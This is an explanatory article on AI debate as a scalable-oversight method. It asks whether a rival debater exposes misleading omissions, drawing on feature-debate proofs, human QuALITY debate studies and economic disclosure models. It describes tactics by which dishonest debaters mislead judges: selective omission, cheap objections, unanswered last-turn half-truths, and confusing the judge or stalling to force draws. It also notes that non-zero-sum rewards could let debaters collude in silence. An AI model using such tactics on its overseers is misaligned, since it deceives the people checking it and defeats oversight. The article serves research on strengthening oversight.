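Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the first of these protocols in *Prover-Estimator Debate* on the AI Alignment Forum. In the comments, Barnes praised the formal work but didn't think it should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts.

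*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* requires that people can easily check whether the answers to the sub-claims would settle the original question. Suppose a debater argues that a bridge is safe because it passed its last inspection and its traffic is within the design limit. Both sub-claims are true, so a rival who checks them at random finds nothing wrong. But the debater has left out the sub-claim about the cables, which is where the problem lies. The omission succeeds unless the judge notices that the list is incomplete. These protocols are therefore better at exposing a hidden falsehood than a missing fact.

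### True statements that point the wrong way

This problem appeared early in debates between humans. Barnes and colleagues noticed that dishonest arguments often divided a problem in the wrong way, then made claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer within that framework. When the dishonest debater presented a convincing case and the honest one could only attack it, the debate seemed to go worse than when the roles were reversed. So the researchers had both debaters present a case and attack the other's, moving at the same time.

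Structured debates can make a misleading implication harder to answer, because each round narrows the dispute to one claim. In the bridge debate, the inspection result and the traffic figures are misleading only when taken together, so the rival loses if it challenges either one.

By the end of 2020, the researchers had also let debaters choose to argue about which answer is better based on everything both sides had said in the round. The rival can then argue that an inspection that skipped the cables is weak evidence that the bridge is safe. The zero-sum reward gives the rival a reason to do so.

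This remedy makes the judge's job harder, because the judge must decide how well a whole set of claims supports an answer. Barnes and colleagues had wanted debates to depend on very small claims, because they thought judges were more likely to be able to assess such claims in fields they don't understand. The remedy also can't help a rival that doesn't know about the cables.

### Impressions that don't affect the verdict

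When a debate is about which answer is better, the rival has no reason to correct a false impression about anything else. In a zero-sum game scored only on the judge's ruling, like the one in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, neither debater's score changes when the judge learns a fact that doesn't affect the ruling.

Suppose the question is whether to close the bridge, and the debater in favour wins by revealing that the inspectors skipped the cables. Both debaters also know that the same inspectors skipped the cables on five other bridges. Neither has a reason to mention this, because the winner didn't need it and it wouldn't have helped the loser. The judge closes this bridge and assumes that the others are fine. The verdict is right, but the judge's false belief about the other bridges may matter more than the original question.

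Rewarding debaters according to the judge's stated probability would give the rival a reason to correct the judge's overconfidence even when the correction wouldn't change the verdict. It wouldn't help with the other five bridges unless someone also asked about them. More generally, as Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, a correct verdict doesn't determine which true statements the debaters choose to make.

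The rules that Barnes and colleagues used told judges to punish misleading statements. This gives the rival a reason to expose side issues, as long as it can point to a misleading statement by the speaker. Neither debater mentioned the five bridges, so the judge's false belief came from their silence and neither has a statement to attack.

### Facts that only one debater can reveal

Competition can also fail when the missing fact bears directly on the outcome. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's drug-company example, each company does better by not letting consumers find out whether its drug works for them. Breaking down company A's sales by the two types of consumer shows why.

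| Who discloses | A's sales to those who always buy | A's sales to those who need better than even odds | A's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Only A | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Only B | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| Both | 25% | 9% | 34% |

*Figures are shares of all consumers.*

If only A discloses, the consumers who always buy go to B when they learn that A's drug doesn't work for them, because B's still might work. A's sales to this group fall from 25% to 10%. A gains 10% from the choosier consumers, which is less than it loses.

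Silence would still be profitable without the choosier consumers, who give the companies a shared interest in whether results are disclosed. The other consumers always buy one drug or the other, so A gains a sale only when B loses one, as in a zero-sum debate. If A discloses, its sales to this group fall from 25% to 10% when B is silent, and from 40% to 25% when B discloses too. Revealing B's results instead would raise A's sales to this group from 25% to 40%, but A can reveal only its own.

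Debaters who gather their own evidence may be in the same position as the companies. If each AI runs its own tests on the bridge and chooses which to report, the rival can't expose a failed test it never saw. Developers could reduce this problem by giving each debater the full record of the other's tests.

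## Whether the missing fact fits into the turns and words allowed

A rival that has the full record of the other side's tests, and wants to use it, still needs enough turns and words to do so. In the bridge example, it needs only one sentence about the cables. But suppose the speaker shows the judge two alarming photographs of the bridge and leaves out forty normal sensor readings. No single reading outweighs a photograph, so the rival has to show the judge many readings, and the debate may end before it has done so.

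### Debates made of single facts

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, by Kovařík and Carey, studies this problem with a simple model called feature debate. The world is a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The correct answer to the question is a number that depends on some of these features, such as the probability that a bridge is safe. Both debaters know every value. They state their answers at the same time, then take turns revealing one feature until each has revealed *N*. The model leaves out lying, because a rival could point out a false value and the judge could check it, so a debater can mislead the judge only by choosing which features to reveal.

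The judge starts with accurate probabilities for each possible world and updates them correctly on every revealed value. The judge's only mistake is to treat the features as if they were revealed at random, without considering why a debater chose one over another.

A debater's reward is the distance between the rival's answer and the judge's final estimate, minus the distance between its own answer and that estimate. If Alice answers 70%, Bob answers 30% and the judge ends at 60%, Alice gains 30 − 10 = 20 points and Bob loses 20. A debater therefore scores highest by giving the answer the judge will end up believing, whether or not it is true.

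### One turn too few

Kovařík and Carey prove that *N* turns per debater are enough if the answer depends on at most *N* features (Proposition 9). Either debater can then reveal everything relevant without help, so the judge will learn the answer and neither debater can gain by giving a different one. The debaters have 2*N* turns between them, but the guarantee relies on only *N* of them, because the debater who benefits from hiding the truth can use all its turns to reveal irrelevant facts.

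Proposition 10 shows that if the answer depends on *N* + 1 features, the judge's final estimate can be as wrong as possible.

The example behind this result is a question whose answer is yes only if several conditions all hold. Say a bridge is safe only if all 11 of its critical parts are sound, which they are, and each debater has ten turns. The honest debater shows that ten parts are sound. The rival talks about the paint and the opening date, and never mentions the eleventh part. The judge's belief about that part stays where it started, whether they gave it a 50% chance of being sound or a 1% chance.

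To reach the maximum error, Kovařík and Carey let each feature take any value from 0 to 1 and count a part as sound only if its value is exactly 1. The judge gives any exact value a probability of zero, and so ends up certain that a safe bridge is unsafe. An error that large requires a judge who considered the truth almost impossible beforehand. With a more open-minded judge, the error depends on how many turns are missing. If the judge gives each part a 50% chance of being sound, a debater who is one turn short leaves the judge 50% confident that the bridge is safe, and one who is three turns short leaves the judge 12.5% confident.

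Only the debater arguing that the bridge is safe faces this difficulty. If one of the 11 parts were faulty, the opposing debater could show this in a single turn. A tight limit on turns and words therefore leaves room to expose a hidden defect, such as the unexamined cables, but perhaps not to restore a long list of reassuring facts.

Other questions are hard for both sides. One example is a light with 11 switches that is on when an odd number of them are up, so flipping any switch turns it on or off. If the judge thinks each switch is equally likely to be up or down, they learn nothing about the light from the positions of ten switches, because the last one could still change the answer. Both debaters do best by answering 50%, and since the light is either on or off, that answer is off by one half for every arrangement of the switches.

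The judge's confidence doesn't show whether the judge is right either. If the judge expects each switch to be up only 1% of the time, they start out 90% sure that the light is off. When a debater reveals one switch that is up, the judge becomes 91% sure that the light is on. A second makes the judge 92% sure that it is off again, so whichever debater speaks last wins.

Short debates do better when the facts differ greatly in importance. In another version of the model, each turn reveals only which half of its remaining range a feature's value lies in. Suppose the most important feature can change the answer by at most 50 percentage points, the next by 25, the next by 12.5, and so on. An honest debater with 15 turns can spend five on the first feature, four on the second, and then three, two and one on the next three. By the calculation in Kovařík and Carey's proof, this brings the judge to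 within 7/64 of the truth, or about 11 percentage points, whatever the rival does, even counting the facts that nobody had time to mention.

### Many weak facts against a few strong ones

The photographs and sensor readings are closer to a case in which each fact is independent evidence, like the pros and cons of buying a particular car. Here it helps to express the judge's belief as log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability the judge gives to an answer. A probability of 50% is 0 in log-odds, and higher probabilities are positive. Each fact has a weight, which is the logarithm of how many times likelier the fact would be if the answer were true than if it were false. The weights simply add up:

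final log-odds = starting log-odds + weight shown for the answer − weight shown against it

Each debater should reveal its heaviest facts, and use irrelevant ones if it runs out.

Suppose the judge starts at 50%. The side with the true answer has ten facts with a weight of 0.5 each, and the side with the false answer has two facts with a weight of 2 each. A fact with a weight of 0.5 is about 1.6 times likelier if the answer it supports is true, and a fact with a weight of 2 is about 7.4 times likelier. Together, the facts give the true answer a net weight of 5 − 4 = +1, which corresponds to a probability of 73%.

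| Turns for each side | Weight shown for the truth | Weight shown against it | Final log-odds | Judge's probability for the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | −1.5 | 18% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | −3 | 5% |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | −2 | 12% |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 5 | 4 | +1 | 73% |

With two turns each, the judge is about 95% sure of the wrong answer. The rival knows all ten facts that the other side left out and has every reason to state them, but it has room for only two. The judge does worse with two turns each than with one, so adding turns can hurt at first. The two sides are even at eight turns each.

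A judge who considered how the debaters chose their facts would do somewhat better, since they would notice that the side with the false answer had nothing relevant to say from its third turn on. With only two turns each, the debate would end before the judge could see this. Heckett and Conitzer's ranking rule would help here, because it favours whichever side has more facts to choose from.

Kovařík and Carey also give a way to tell when a short debate is safe to trust. If both sides present their heaviest facts first, no remaining fact can weigh more than the heavier of the last two shown. In the two-turn debate, eight of the 12 relevant facts remain and the heavier of the last two has a weight of 2, so the rest could move the log-odds by up to 16, a bound far too loose to be useful. If the last facts had weighed only 0.05, the remaining eight could move the log-odds by no more than 0.4,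 and a judge at 73% would know that seeing all the evidence could not bring them below about 65%. To calculate this bound, the judge needs to know roughly how many relevant facts there are, and someone new to the subject may not know that.

### Cheap objections and the last word

A debater can also use up the rival's turns. Feature debate represents this with an unlikely problem and an equally unlikely fix. Before anyone raises the problem, the pair doesn't affect the judge's estimate. Once a debater reveals the problem, the estimate falls to zero and stays there until the rival reveals the fix. The fix may consist of several facts, so the rival may need several turns to answer what the debater raised in one.

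In the bridge debate, a debater might say truthfully that a survey found a crack in the main girder. The rival then has to explain that engineers replaced the girder, that the new one passed a load test, and that an independent laboratory confirmed the result. If each such answer takes three turns, a rival with ten turns who needs four for its own case can answer only two objections. Answering a third would leave one turn for its own case.

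Each of these objections is a half-truth because it mentions the crack but not the repair. The rival can expose the omission, but doing so uses more of the allowed turns and words than making the objection did. Kovařík and Carey suggest holding a separate debate about whether a debater is arguing fairly, though they warn that this question may be harder to judge than the original one.

The problem is worst in the final turn, when the rival can't reply. Suppose the debater who calls the bridge safe waits until then to mention that it passed its last inspection. The judge becomes 90% confident that the bridge is safe, and the rival can't point out that the inspectors skipped the cables. If the debater had mentioned the inspection one turn earlier, the rival could have replied, and the judge could have ended at 64%.

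In feature debate, a debater never does worse by speaking second than by speaking first. Kovařík and Carey use this to test for bad debates by running the debate in both orders and comparing the results. If the judge ends at 80% in one order and 50% in the other, at least one of those figures is 15 points or more from the truth. But the test misses some failures. In the example with ten weak facts and two strong ones, the judge ends at 5% whoever goes first, because the order doesn't change which facts each side reveals.

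Choosing the order at random is fair to the debaters, but the judge still hears an unanswered half-truth at the end. Banning new evidence from the last turns, as Liu and colleagues did in their detective debates, prevents a late surprise but also stops a rival from answering a late half-truth with a new fact. Another option is not to tell the debaters which turn will be the last.

### Committing to a total

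Feature debate doesn't let debaters make a broad claim and then defend it, as they can in a real argument. Kovařík and Carey themselves think such claims, and the commitments they create, are critical to whether debate works. A debater who commits to a total can settle a question about a very large number of facts in a few turns.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. There are 172 primes between 1 and 1,024. Suppose Alice leaves one out and claims there are 171. The rules require her to say how many lie in each half of the range, and the two figures must add up to 171. The correct figures are 97 and 75, so at least one of hers is wrong. Bob points to a half she has miscounted, and Alice has to divide it in the same way. The disputed range shrinks from 1,024 numbers to 512, then 256, and after ten halvings it contains a single number. The judge only has to check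 that Alice's figures add up and whether that last number is prime.

Even if Bob knows which prime is missing, naming it wouldn't be enough, because Alice could reply that she had counted it, and a total of 171 wouldn't show whether she had. Each halving commits her to a count for a smaller range, until she can no longer change her story. Commitment limited the liar in the digit game in the same way.

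An honest Alice benefits too. She can claim a count of 172 without listing the items, because Bob can't point to a half with a wrong count. This removes the difficulty with the bridge's 11 parts. In feature debate, the judge treats any part that nobody has mentioned as unknown, which helps the rival. When a debater can claim that all 11 parts are sound and the judge accepts any claim the rival doesn't challenge, the honest debater no longer loses by leaving parts unmentioned and gains when the rival stays silent.

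The same approach could work for the ten weak facts. In one turn, the honest debater could claim to have ten independent facts with a weight of 0.5 each and offer to prove any of them. If the rival can't find a false one, a judge who accepts the claim ends at 73% rather than 5%. Irving and colleagues suggest something similar for arguments that combine many weak pieces of evidence. Each debater would state its confidence in every point, so that a rival could attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated it. They add that this needs testing, because people often find such arguments hard to judge.

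### When real questions allow it

Halving works for primes because everyone agrees on which numbers the total covers, the parts add up to the whole, and anyone can check a single number. A question such as "How many of these 1,024 test records report a failure?" has the same structure, but "Is this bridge safe?" has it only if the debaters first agree on a complete list of what makes a bridge safe.

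The rival also has to know which half contains the error. If it doesn't, it can fall back on random checks like those in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, but these suit only claims that would still hold despite a few mistakes. For such claims, the rival's chance of catching a false one doesn't shrink as the list grows. In the published papers example, one check has at least a one in four chance of catching a false claim whether there are 99 papers or 99,000.

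Alice's count of 171 primes is at the opposite extreme, because a single omission makes it false. A rival who picks one of the 1,024 numbers at random has about a 0.1% chance of hitting the missing prime, while a rival who knows where it is can reach it by halving the range ten times. A short debate can therefore correct an omission if the rival knows where the missing fact is, or if the claim is wrong by a wide enough margin for random checks to find an error.

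Some questions can't be settled in the turns and words allowed, whatever the rules. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who says this about a question and can defend it. In their example, the debaters have 100 moves to establish who would win a board game. Alice says that the game will take longer than that, then plays to delay the result. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has proved her wrong, and otherwise she has shown that the debate is too short. Developers would notice if debaters said they didn't know all the time, but might miss a debater who should have said so and didn't, if the rival couldn't win by pointing it out.

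### How much the judge has to read

The debaters can write far more than the judge reads. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many bits (single yes-or-no entries) of the input and the debate a judge must look at to reach the right verdict.

A method called cross-examination applies to any question that a fixed sequence of simple logical steps can answer. Alice writes down the result of every step. Bob either accepts her work or names one step whose result doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge reads which step Bob named, Alice's result for it, and its two inputs. For a computation of *s* steps, the judge reads log₂(*s*) + 3 bits, which is 13 bits for 1,024 steps.

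Another of their methods resembles halving. Suppose two debaters disagree about whether all 1,024 parts of a machine are sound. The debater who says they aren't picks the half that contains the faulty part, then the half of that half that contains it, and so on until one part is left. The judge reads the ten choices and looks at that part, for a total of 11 bits.

The number of queries a judge needs rises with the complexity of the problem, although very slowly. For an input of a million bits, cross-examination takes 23 queries if the computation has a million steps and 43 if it has a trillion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that around 20 are enough however complex the problem. That is a little low, because 20 is roughly the minimum for any question whose answer depends on all million bits.

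These figures count only reading. For the million-step computation, Alice still has to write a million entries, and the judge can read less only if she writes all of them. She can't leave one out unnoticed, because everyone knows the full list of steps in advance. An argument about a bridge has no such list, so a debater can omit the inspection report without leaving an obvious gap.

The proofs also assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list several open questions, including whether debates between real language models show the same savings, and what happens when the judge is a language model whose workings the debaters can't inspect.

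### Debates between people about short stories

In 2022 and 2023, researchers based mainly at New York University published three studies in which one person argued for the correct answer to a question about a story and another argued for a wrong one. The questions all came from QuALITY, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The studies differed in how much room they gave for replies, but also in other ways.

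| | One turn | Two turns | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room for each side | 500 characters, plus one to three quotes of up to 250 | The same, plus one counter-argument | 750 characters a round, of which up to 250 can be quotes |
| Judge's access to the story | All of it, for 90 seconds | All of it, for up to 5 minutes per judgment | Only what the debaters quote |
| Who ends the debate | Fixed length | Fixed length | The judge |
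| Judges' accuracy with arguments | 68–72% | 72% | 84% |
| Comparison | 72–74% with quotes but no arguments | 75% with quotes but no arguments | 74% with consultancy |

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers and recruited 194 online workers as judges. On the largest group of questions, about half the total, judges were right 68.0% of the time with only the story and 73.3% with the writers' chosen quotes as well. Adding arguments to the quotes brought no further improvement, with judges right 71.7% of the time.

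The writers worked independently, so neither could point out what the other had left out. The judge could learn a missing fact only from the opposing case or from 90 seconds of skimming. Parrish and colleagues suggested that debate may depend on counter-arguments in which each side points out the other's shortcomings. They also found that judges slightly favoured the side that gave them more, with ten extra words raising an answer's chance of being chosen by about 1.2 percentage points and an extra quote raising it by 4.2.

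The same group's next study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a reply. The researchers told ten writers to each respond to an existing argument rather than simply make a case for the other answer. They also chose the 16 best of 32 judges and gave them more time.

The arguments made no measurable difference to judges' accuracy. Judges who saw the first arguments were right 72.8% of the time, and 72.2% of the time after reading the counter-arguments. Judges who saw only the quotes were right 74.8% of the time at both stages. When the payments changed to reward judges for abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure, the arguments still had no significant effect.

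The writers mostly responded to the other side, as the researchers had asked. In a sample that the researchers read closely, 90% of the counter-arguments for the correct answer clearly did so, as did 85% of those for the wrong answer. One exchange concerned an alien ship that had captured some passengers. The correct answer was that its main concern was to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer was that it was taking them to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer called the opposing argument deceptive for leaving out the masters' ill intent, and quoted lines suggesting that the ship was a trap. The quotes were genuine, but they didn't show that the masters were bounty hunters. A charge of omission can itself mislead, and the other writer would have needed another turn to answer this one.

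These results are weak evidence that opposing debaters fail to expose omissions, because the judges could look through the whole story. If the judges found some of the missing facts themselves, an opposing debater had less to add.

### Longer debates and why honest debaters lost them

Michael and colleagues changed several conditions at once. Their judges never saw the story, could question the debaters after each round, and decided when to stop, so a debater could seldom count on having the last word. Each extra round slightly lowered the judge's score. The 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, included 12 members of the university's debating team.

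The 84% accuracy came from 154 debates. The researchers estimate that no judge could have scored much above 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had doubtful answers. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds and revealed 3.5% of the story, while consultancies averaged 4.0 rounds and revealed 5.8%, yet judges were less accurate after consultancies.

The three studies can't show that the longer format made debate work. An average of 2.7 rounds is not much longer than two turns, and the judges' questions, the hidden story and the possibility of another round may all have mattered more. The comparisons also differ, since Parrish and colleagues compared arguments with quotes alone, while Michael and colleagues compared two debaters with one consultant. Michael and colleagues say that the accuracy figures aren't comparable between the studies.

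Their record of what went wrong is more informative about the limits on turns and words. They read all of the roughly 25 debates that the judge got wrong and noted the causes, allowing more than one per debate.

| Recorded cause | Share of wrongly judged debates |
|---|---|
| The honest debater did not present important evidence when it was needed | 46% |
| The judge overlooked a clear argument by the honest debater | 38% |
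| The dishonest debater played to a false intuition of the judge's | 29% |
| The judge ended the debate after one round | 25% |
| A debater did not respond to the other side | 21% |
| The judge misread or misinterpreted the question | 17% |
| The judge changed their mind and stopped at once | 8% |

In two of these causes, the judge stopped too soon. In a third of the wrongly judged debates, the judge ended the debate either after the opening statements, which the debaters had written without seeing each other's, or immediately after changing their mind. In both cases, the honest debater had no chance to answer what had persuaded the judge. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring an extra round after the first one and after any change of mind.

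Most debaters who left out an important passage from the story probably missed it or misjudged its value rather than running out of space. Between them, the two debaters used an average of 1,319 of the 1,500 characters available in each round, but only 362 of the 500 they had for quotes, so on average they had room to quote more evidence. Space could still have run out in some debates.

The researchers also ran debates between copies of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. The GPT-4 debaters used just 127 of the 500 characters per round for new quotes, and 35% of what they quoted was repeated, so a higher limit would have helped them little. Judges were right in 78% of these debates and in 80% of consultancies with the same model, a difference too small to be meaningful.

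Judges in a later experiment had mixed views about length. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), a study of language models debating hidden passages, reports a survey answered by 16 of its 21 human judges. Of those who replied, 44% said that more than three rounds would be useful, 56% found longer arguments easier to judge, and 81% said they relied mainly on quotes. The survey collected opinions and didn't test whether longer debates would have made the judges more accurate.

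Stories may also suit short debates unusually well, because a few well-chosen sentences can often settle what happened. Michael and colleagues point out that other knowledge may not fit into so few sentences. An engineer who has inspected hundreds of bridges may sense that one is unsafe without being able to name a decisive fact, and an AI system may learn a pattern from thousands of cases, none of which proves much alone. If a debater leaves out such a pattern, its rival can't restore it with a quotation and can only state it as a broad claim, which helps if the judge can check it.

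## Whether raising the missing fact is worth what it costs

Suppose the rival debater knows that the inspectors skipped the cables and has one turn left, with enough words to say so. Raising the fact would help it more than saying nothing, but it will still leave the fact out if another use of the turn would help more.

### What speaking up can cost

A rival might have a 40% chance of winning. Pointing out the missing fact would raise that chance by 4 percentage points, and an argument about the bridge's age would raise it by 6, but the rival has room for only one of these.

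| Rival's last turn | Rival's chance of winning | Speaker's chance of winning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| States the missing fact | 44% | 56% | 100% |
| Argues from the bridge's age | 46% | 54% | 100% |

The rival talks about the bridge's age and leaves the omission unchallenged. The game is zero-sum throughout, as the totals show. The chances measure how well each argument persuades the judge, so the argument worth 6 points may be the less informative one. With a second turn the rival could use both arguments, so it gives up less by raising the omission when there are more turns.

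Some facts also need explaining before they affect the judge. If the rival needs three turns to explain why a certain steel turns brittle in the cold, and this moves the judge by 12 points, then three ordinary arguments that move the judge by 5 points each would be more effective, with a total of 15. If there is a one in four chance that the judge never follows the explanation, the expected shift from explaining the fact falls to 9 points.

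Raising the missing fact can also damage the rival's own case. Suppose the rival's main evidence is a report of rust by the same inspectors. Pointing out that the inspectors skipped the cables makes them look careless, which takes 10 points from the speaker's case and 7 from the rival's. The net gain is only 3 points, so the argument about the bridge's age is again the better choice for the rival.

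In a zero-sum game, no fact can hurt both debaters overall. Suppose both rely on a careless inspection. If mentioning the carelessness would hurt one debater on balance, the other would gain by mentioning it. Debaters are therefore most likely to omit facts whose effects on the two sides nearly cancel. Those facts can still matter to the judge, who might order a new inspection after learning that the first was careless.

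Zero-sum scoring also gives debaters no reason to agree to ignore each other's omissions, because any deal that helps one hurts the other. Irving and colleagues note that this holds even if debaters remember earlier debates, since repeating a zero-sum game doesn't change the best way to play it.

### Charging for words

A developer who wants short debates might deduct 5 points from a debater for each extra turn. Stating the missing fact would then gain the rival 4 points and lose it 5, so a rival with nothing better to say would stay silent. Without the deduction, it would have stated the fact. The game is no longer zero-sum, because the two scores add up to 100 if the rival is silent and 95 if it speaks. Deducting points for computing time spent rereading the inspection report would have the same effect.

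Giving the 5 points to the speaker would make the game zero-sum again, but the rival would still lose a point overall by raising the fact, and the speaker would gain one. Opposed scores are therefore not enough if raising the fact lowers the rival's own score.

### When the judge may end up confused

The 2020 blog post *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* describes a debater who notices a fatal but hard-to-explain flaw in the other side's proposal. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5%, but would also have a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater points out the flaw if a confused judge means a draw, but doing so becomes counterproductive if it means that both debaters lose.

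The post doesn't explain how the two percentages combine. One reading is that the judge is confused in 10% of debates, and that in the other 90% the debater's chance of winning is five percentage points higher than before. If a draw counts as half a win, the results depend on how likely the debater already was to win.

| Expected score if silent | Score after raising the flaw, confusion is a draw | Score after raising the flaw, confusion means both lose |
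|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27.5% | 22.5% |
| 50% | 54.5% | 49.5% |
| 80% | 81.5% | 76.5% |

Under the both-lose rule, raising the flaw benefits only a debater whose chance of winning is below 45%. A debater whose opponent has successfully omitted a fact is often well behind, so it may raise the flaw under either rule. The both-lose rule most discourages debaters who are level or ahead, and in those cases the judge may be about to accept an answer for incomplete reasons.

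Allowing draws also gives a losing debater a reason to confuse the judge. If a draw counts as half a win, a debater with a 20% chance of winning could raise its expected score to 23% by making a pointless objection that confuses the judge into declaring a draw 10% of the time. Barnes and colleagues list creating confusion and stalling as ways a dishonest debater might force a draw.

A developer could instead reset each debater's chance of winning to what it was just before the confusing exchange. In the example, raising the real flaw would then add 4.5 points regardless of the starting score, and causing confusion alone would add nothing. This requires a judge who can tell when the confusion began and how the debate stood at that point.

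The post similarly warns that rewarding both debaters when both propose good solutions would give each a reason to protect the shared reward by not pointing out the other's flaws. It concludes that any departure from fully opposed rewards is likely to create this kind of conflict, though it says penalties for confusion may suit other uses of argument between AIs.

Opposed rewards may also fail if the debaters disagree about what raising the missing fact would do. A reader's comment on the post led to the example of two enemies who agree that one of them should eat a piece of food, because the eater believes it is chocolate and the other believes it is poison. Similarly, a speaker may expect the missing fact to hurt its case while its rival expects the judge to misunderstand the fact and side with the speaker, so both prefer not to mention it. The reply in the discussion was that copies of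 one model would rarely disagree like this, which favours self-play.

### Economic models of costly disclosure

Milgrom and Roberts's case for competition assumed that evidence was free to present. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) drop that assumption in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*. In their model, two parties each want to raise or lower a decision maker's belief, and their rewards change in proportion to it. Each party may have verifiable evidence, which it can reveal or withhold, but a party with no evidence can't prove that it has none. The parties report at the same time, and their evidence comes from separate sources.

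If disclosure costs nothing, each party reveals exactly what it would have revealed alone. The decision maker still benefits from hearing a second party's evidence.

When disclosure is costly, adding a second party makes the first reveal less. Suppose a party wants the decision maker to believe that a bridge is safe. If the party stays silent, the decision maker will put the probability that the bridge is safe at 50%. Its evidence would raise that to 60%. Disclosure gains the party 10 points and costs it 8, so it discloses.

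If there is a second party, the first trusts its own evidence and so expects the second party's evidence to move the decision maker towards 60% on average, say from 50% to 54%. Disclosing its own evidence would then add only 6 points, so it stays silent. This holds whether the second party is an ally or an opponent.

A cost of concealment has the opposite effect. Suppose disclosing the evidence would leave the decision maker at 40%, while hiding it would leave them at 50% but lose the party 8 points. Alone, the party does better to hide the evidence, because 42 points is more than 40. If it expects a second party's evidence to bring the decision maker down to 47%, hiding is worth only 39 points, so it discloses. Fines can create such a cost. Kartik and colleagues give the example of Honda, which US regulators fined $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims.

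A second party always makes the decision maker better off when there is a concealment cost or no cost at all. It can make the decision maker worse off when there is a disclosure cost, even if the two parties have opposed interests. In one example, both answers start out equally likely, and each party has evidence 80% of the time. The disclosure cost is 0.36, on a scale where moving the decision maker from certainty in one answer to certainty in the other is worth 1.

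Without an opponent, a party reveals both conclusive proof and weaker evidence that supports its answer with 70% probability. It gains about 0.39 by revealing the weaker evidence. With an opponent, that gain falls to just below 0.36, which is too little to make revealing the weaker evidence worthwhile, so each side reveals only conclusive proof. The decision maker's average squared error rises from 0.1864 to 0.19.

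That is an increase of only about 2%, and it occurs only when the disclosure cost is very high. The example shows that opposed parties can leave a decision maker worse off, not that they usually do. A lower disclosure cost doesn't always help either. When the cost rises to 0.38, there is an equilibrium in which the error is back at 0.1864.

Kartik and colleagues show that opposed parties with shared evidence, such as debaters who read the same passage, each reveal less than they would alone, even if disclosure is free. When both are silent, the decision maker has less reason to suspect either of hiding bad news, because the other would have reported any it knew. But when disclosure is free, a fact that one party hides stays hidden only if the other doesn't know it.

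### When hearing only one side helps

*Strategic communication with reporting costs* (Emons and Fluet, 2019) assumes that both parties know the truth and that either can prove it for a fee. A decision maker wants the decision to match the true value, while one party wants it low and the other wants it high. If neither reports, the decision maker picks a default. Each party pays to report only when the truth would move the decision in its favour by more than the fee, so neither party reports values close to the default.

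Suppose a court has to set compensation between $0 and $100,000, and proving the right amount costs either side $10,000. The right amount is most likely to be near $50,000, and the probability falls in a straight line to zero at $0 and $100,000. The court can hear both sides or refuse to hear the claimant, who wants a high award.

| | Both sides may report | Only the defendant may report |
|---|---|---|
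| Award if nobody reports | $50,000 | $80,000 |
| Amounts that nobody reports | $40,000 to $60,000 | $70,000 to $100,000 |
| Share of cases with no report | 36% | 18% |
| Average squared error, with the first case as 100 | 100 | 79 |

The claimant's right to report makes the defendant disclose less. The defendant reports only amounts below $40,000 when the court hears both sides, but everything below $70,000 when it hears only the defendant, because silence then leads to an $80,000 award. Hearing only the defendant widens the range of hidden amounts, but those amounts are less common. If all amounts were equally likely, barring the claimant from reporting would make no difference here. Emons and Fluet show more generally that a second party limits how wide the hidden range can be, but may leave it where most cases fall.

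In an AI debate, a charge for each turn could have the same effect as the fee. A rival would then leave small omissions uncorrected, and many of these could add up to a serious error. Without such a charge, this result is not a reason to remove the rival.

Finding a fact can take a lot of work even when stating it takes little. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2017) models experts who pay to acquire information and then choose whether to reveal it. When rewards are proportional to the decision maker's belief, one expert's investigation reduces the other's incentive to investigate. The decision maker may prefer to consult a single biased expert, even if one with the opposite bias is available. An opposing AI debater that has to search a long archive for the omitted fact may likewise decide the search isn't worth the effort.

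*Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2022) reports much better results for competition. In its model, parties with exactly opposed interests choose which investigations to run before anyone knows the results, and the investigations cost nothing. In most such games, every equilibrium reveals the truth, because a party doing worse than it would under full disclosure can reveal everything.

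One exception is a reward that changes in direct proportion to the decision maker's belief. Before anyone knows the result of an honest test, its expected effect on that belief is zero, so neither party has a reason to run it. Rewarding debaters in proportion to the judge's probability encourages them to reveal facts they already know, as an earlier example showed, but gives them no reason to commission a new inspection. A reward for winning the verdict can give them a reason when the inspection might change that verdict.

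### Making the speaker answer

Barnes and colleagues proposed a form of cross-examination that could expose omissions while taking less of the judge's time. It differs from the step-checking method of the same name. A debater asks about an earlier statement by its opponent, and a copy of the opponent, restored to the moment just after it made that statement, answers. The question and answer are each limited to 200 characters. The exchange happens outside the main debate, so the judge spends no time on it unless the debater decides to show it.

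Questioning a copy of a debater from an earlier point in the debate is designed to deal with ambiguity. In a debate about a melting iceberg with an air bubble inside, the dishonest debater could switch between counting the air and leaving it out, depending on which part of its argument was under attack. The earlier copy doesn't know where the attack will come, so it can't tailor its answer.

The same method could work on an omission. After the speaker says that the bridge passed its inspection, the rival asks the copy, "Did the inspectors examine the cables?" If the copy says no, the rival can quote the speaker's admission. If it says yes, the inspection report disproves the lie. If it avoids the question, the judge can see that. A speaker that expects the question may mention the cables from the start.

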